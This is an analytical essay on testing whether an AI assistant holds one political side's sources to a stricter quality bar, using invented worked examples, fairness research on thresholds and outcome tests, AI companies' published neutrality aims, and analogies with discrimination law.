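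The most likely mistake is to use the wrong accuracy difference. In the invented pool, A's pages are more accurate than B's by 0.14 on average. But if the text reveals each page's quality level, pages that look alike are equally accurate, so the name adds no information and *d* is zero. An auditor who subtracted 0.14 would then excuse a double standard. Subtracting the full 0.14 would be right only if the text revealed nothing about quality. An auditor who compares a name gap with the outlets' average ratings makes the same mistake.

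To estimate *d*, an auditor could hide the names on real pages from both sides and measure how often the assistant cites each page. The auditor would then match pages from opposite sides that are cited equally often, since the assistant rates these as equally good, and compare the accuracy of their claims. With 1,000 claims from each side and an accuracy of around 85%, the margin of error on the difference would be about three percentage points, small enough to distinguish a difference of 0.04 from one of 0.10. Repeated mistakes within an outlet and biased fact-checkers would still be problems.

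An auditor could avoid measuring *d* by using news agency reports. Outlets on both sides publish stories from agencies such as the Associated Press, often word for word. The auditor could show the assistant one of these stories, with the agency's byline, under the names of two outlets that published it unchanged. The story is equally accurate in both places, and the assistant can see from the byline who wrote it, so accuracy can't justify any name gap. The test would cover only agency stories, though, and an assistant might treat the outlets' own reporting differently.

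## Is one quality bar for all sources the right standard?

In every test so far, different quality bars for the two sides count as a fault. The main argument for that view starts from the harms and benefits of each decision. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) makes this argument for loans and bail, and the argument carries over to citations. Goel also helped develop the threshold test, the robust outcome test and risk-adjusted regression, which all build on the standard of a single bar.

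Suppose a correct claim is worth *b* to the reader and a false one costs *c*. Citing a page of quality *q* is worthwhile if:

*qb* − (1 − *q*)*c* ≥ 0, which means *q* ≥ *c* / (*b* + *c*)

If *b* is 3 and *c* is 7, the bar is 0.70. The formula doesn't include which side a page is on, so the same bar is best for both sides as long as how much a true or false claim matters doesn't depend on who publishes it.

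Equal citation rates, by contrast, reduce accuracy. In the base case, the fair assistant cites 80% of A's pages and 50% of B's. To cite 65% of each without changing the total, it would have to drop 150 A pages of quality 0.75 and add 150 B pages of quality 0.55. With one claim checked per page, this swap would add about 30 false claims.

Corbett-Davies and Goel find the same conflict in bail data from Broward County, Florida. If the best policy were to detain anyone with at least a 25% risk of violent reoffending, detaining both races at equal rates would require a bar of 16% for one and 31% for the other. In an expanded version of the paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) conclude that common mathematical definitions of fairness typically lead to policies that are worse on every goal than some alternative.

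The argument for one bar assumes that mistakes are equally harmful for everyone and that the value of one decision doesn't depend on the others. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. The second assumption is especially doubtful for citations.

### Choosing five sources together

Corbett-Davies and Goel make an exception for university admissions, where a diverse group of students may benefit everyone, so the value of admitting one applicant depends on who else gets in. Similarly, the value of each source an assistant cites depends on the others, because the reader sees them together.

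Suppose a claim seems as likely to be true as false, and a page that is right 90% of the time supports it. The claim is now 90% likely to be true. If a second, equally reliable page has checked the claim independently and agrees, the probability rises to:

0.9² / (0.9² + 0.1²) ≈ 99%

If the second page only reprints the first, the probability stays at 90%.

Now suppose that someone asks about a proposed cap on rents. The search returns eight pages and the assistant has room for five.

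| Pages | Side | Quality | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four copies of one news agency report | A | 0.95 | What the bill would do |
| One page | A | 0.90 | Rents in cities that have a cap |
| One page | B | 0.85 | Effects on new building |
| One page | B | 0.80 | Effects on repairs |
| One page | B | 0.75 | Legal challenges |

We can measure how informative the citations are by the expected number of subjects on which the reader gets a correct claim. The five pages of highest quality are the four copies and A's other page. Since the copies are right or wrong together, these five pages score 0.95 + 0.90 = 1.85. One copy and the four other pages score 4.25. This more informative set includes a B page of quality 0.75 but leaves out three A pages of quality 0.95, so it doesn't apply one quality bar to all sources.

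The assistant would have dropped the extra copies just as readily if they had come from B, but an auditor could easily mistake this choice for favouritism. The assistant cites 40% of A's pages and all of B's, and A's cited pages are more accurate (92.5% against 80%). If the same pattern held over many questions, the robust outcome test would indicate a higher bar for A.

Defenders of a single bar can reply that it should apply to what a page adds:

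added value = value of the set with the page − value of the set without it

Once the assistant has cited one copy of the agency report, another copy adds nothing, while B's weakest page adds 0.75. A single bar of 0.70 for added value would therefore produce a more informative set of sources. This would still treat sources equally and change only the measure.

To measure added value, an auditor could:

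1. list the relevant claims on every candidate page;
2. group the claims that repeat each other, and note which pages copied them from the same original;
3. check the claims, and calculate how much each page adds to the other pages the assistant cited;
4. draw each side's selection curve against added value instead of quality.

To check whether the assistant rejected a copy of an agency report to avoid repetition, the auditor can remove the other copies from the same search results and run the answer again. If the assistant now cites the copy it had passed over, it was probably avoiding repetition. But if outlets on both sides publish the same report and the assistant always cites A's copy, it favours A. Avoiding repetition can't explain that choice, because either copy would add the same information.

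The hardest part is deciding which subjects matter. The example gives legal challenges the same weight as the contents of the bill, and not everyone would agree with that weighting. An outlet could also seem more informative by splitting one argument into five. The auditor should agree on the subjects and their weights with people from both sides before looking at the citations.

### Should the other side always get a place?

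Some people think an assistant should give readers the strongest opposing source even when that source falls below the bar. They argue that readers can't judge a position fairly if they know it only from its opponents, and that someone who gets all their information from an assistant may never learn what it left out. Others answer that citing one page for each side is misleading when nearly all the evidence supports one side.

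AI companies' published rules treat opposing views differently depending on the question. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, separates factual questions from moral ones (OpenAI, 2025). On whether the Earth is flat, for example, the assistant should rely on reliable sources and emphasize the best-supported position. On whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally give context and a range of views without taking a stance. The assistant should avoid "false neutrality" where no valid opposing view exists.

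On topics with several perspectives, OpenAI wants the assistant to present the strongest arguments for each position and to give each one attention in proportion to how widely people accept it and how well the evidence supports it. These aims can conflict when an answer has only five citations. A position that deserves 5% of the attention would get a quarter of a citation, so the assistant has to give it either no citations or one, which is a fifth of the list. Acceptance and evidence can also conflict, as when half the public believes something that most studies contradict.

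Anthropic has similar aims. According to Fortune (2025), it instructs Claude to use neutral terms, avoid unsolicited political opinions and be able to pass the "Ideological Turing Test", which means describing a view so well that its supporters would accept the description. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic also concedes there is no agreed definition or measure of political bias.

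The companies' tests of these aims mostly don't cover how a model chooses its sources. Anthropic's even-handedness score compares answers to paired prompts from opposing political viewpoints. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts one-sided coverage as bias only where several legitimate viewpoints exist and the user hasn't asked for just one. It excludes web search because separate systems handle retrieval and source selection. A model could do well on both tests and still hold one side's pages to a higher bar.

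Much of the disagreement disappears if the assistant applies the bar to each claim it cites a page for. Suppose a campaign group publishes a page in favour of higher taxes on the wealthy. Its revenue estimates may be right only 55% of the time, but the page is an excellent source for what the group wants and why. The assistant can cite it for the group's argument and use a better source for the revenue estimates. Readers then see the case in its supporters' own words, and the bar for factual claims stays the same.

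This doesn't help when the dispute is purely factual and the best opposing page is probably wrong. The case for an equal bar is stronger there, because a lower bar would give readers a less reliable claim just to create balance. The assistant can still mention that some people disagree and explain what the evidence shows.

Deciding which questions are factual can be political, since treating an unresolved dispute as settled would exclude one side's sources. An auditor should classify the questions before seeing the citations and report results for factual questions separately from the rest.

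An auditor can also distinguish a policy of balance from favouritism. An assistant that always includes the best page from each side will seem to have a lower bar for whichever side has the weaker pages on a given question, which will sometimes be A and sometimes B. An assistant that includes weaker pages only when they are B's is favouring B.

### When one bar hides a bad measure

A single bar can still be unfair if the assistant estimates quality badly. Corbett-Davies and Goel illustrate this with a bank that wants to avoid lending to Black applicants, so it estimates risk from postcode alone and ignores income and credit history. Within each area, Black and white applicants default at similar rates, so the estimates are correct on average for both groups. But Black applicants tend to live in areas with more defaults, so the bank can refuse nearly all of them while applying one rule to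 everyone. This practice, which is close to illegal redlining, also turns away creditworthy customers and loses the bank money.

An assistant could do something similar by judging a page's quality by its outlet's age or fame. Suppose it judges the 2,000 invented pages only by whether their outlets are more than 20 years old. On both sides, pages from older outlets are 87% accurate on average and pages from newer ones 67%. With a bar of 0.70, the assistant cites every page from an older outlet and none from a newer one.

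| | Side A | Side B |
|---|---|---|
| Pages from older outlets (all cited) | 800 | 100 |
| Pages from newer outlets (all rejected) | 200 | 900 |
| Accuracy of cited pages | 87% | 87% |
| Cited at quality 0.95 | 560 of 600 (93%) | 70 of 200 (35%) |
| Cited at quality 0.75 | 160 of 200 (80%) | 20 of 300 (7%) |
| Cited at quality 0.55 | 80 of 200 (40%) | 10 of 500 (2%) |

The assistant rejects 410 of B's 500 pages of quality 0.75 or higher, but only 80 of A's 800. The outcome test does not detect this gap because the cited pages from A and B are equally accurate, so the robust outcome test is inconclusive. An auditor who adjusted for the age of the outlet would also find no gap, which is another case of included-variable bias.

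The rule is also wasteful. The assistant cites 900 pages with an average accuracy of 87%. If it judged the pages themselves and kept the bar at 0.70, it could cite 1,300 pages with about the same accuracy.

This result can be unintentional. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that inexperienced designers can cause the same harm by leaving important information out of a model. An assistant given only a short extract may have little information to judge it by besides the outlet's name.

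Age and fame do carry information about sources in the example, and plausibly about real ones too. A site created for one election campaign has no record of correcting its mistakes, whereas an old newspaper does. Reading and checking every page also takes time and money. So an assistant doesn't have to ignore an outlet's age, but it is unfair to let age decide when better evidence is available for a reasonable amount of time and money.

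### What discrimination law can and can't add

American discrimination law protects people, for example when they apply for jobs, loans or housing. It doesn't give news outlets a right to equal treatment by an AI assistant, so its distinction between disparate treatment and disparate impact is only an analogy here.

According to Grossman and colleagues, disparate treatment includes statistical discrimination as well as decisions based on hostility. The equivalent for an AI assistant is marking a page down because of its political side.

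Disparate impact concerns the effects of a rule, whatever its purpose. Grossman and colleagues describe a legal test with three parts, which we can apply to the rule about older outlets:

1. **Does the rule affect one group much more?** In employment cases, courts often look for a selection rate below four fifths of the other group's. The assistant cites 10% of B's pages and 80% of A's, so B's rate is one eighth of A's.
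2. **Does the rule serve a legitimate goal?** The developer would have to show this. It could point out that older outlets are more accurate on average.
3. **Would another rule serve the goal as well with a smaller disparity?** The challenger would have to show this. Judging the pages themselves gives the same accuracy, with citation rates of 80% and 50%.

The rule about older outlets would probably fail the third part if judging the pages is practical. Grossman and colleagues note that courts haven't clearly decided when an employer must adopt a more complex method. The alternative still leaves B's rate below four fifths of A's, but the difference in page quality justifies that gap.

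The case for a single threshold conflicts with the doctrine of disparate treatment in one respect. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision-makers should sometimes use group membership to improve their estimates. In Broward County, women who scored seven on the COMPAS risk scale reoffended about as often as men who scored five. A judge who ignored sex would overestimate these women's risk of reoffending.

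By the same reasoning, an assistant could use a page's political side to estimate its accuracy, but it would then trust careful outlets less because of mistakes by others on their side. The comparison with COMPAS is weaker here because an assistant can often use an outlet's own record or the page itself, which would be better evidence of accuracy than the outlet's politics.

Other critics object to judging fairness by thresholds alone. Error rates, such as the share of harmless defendants a judge detains, can differ between groups even under a fair rule. The legal scholar Deborah Hellman argues that such a gap is still a reason to suspect unfairness and investigate further. Grossman and colleagues accept that this weaker claim avoids the statistical problem. But they object that people without statistical training would struggle to interpret such gaps, and that courts already start from selection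 rates, which are easier to understand. These are reasons to look at selection rates first, but they don't show that a gap in error rates is never worth investigating.

The law professor Aziz Huq questions whether detention is equally harmful across racial groups. If it does more social harm to Black communities, a different threshold for Black defendants might be right. In the formula for citations, a larger *c* would likewise raise the bar. But the harm from a false claim depends mainly on its subject, since bad medical advice does more harm than a wrong football score. A developer can set a higher bar for medicine without considering political sides. Someone who wanted a higher bar for one side would have to show that its errors do more harm than the other side's errors on the same subject.

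A last argument for unequal bars is that they could improve sources over time. Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a theoretical model of hiring in which lower thresholds for an under-represented group encourage its members to invest in education, until the group no longer needs the lower thresholds. A lower bar for one side's outlets might similarly bring them readers and money to spend on fact-checking, but it might also remove a reason to improve. Either effect would require publishers to adjust their accuracy to win citations, and there is little sign that they do.
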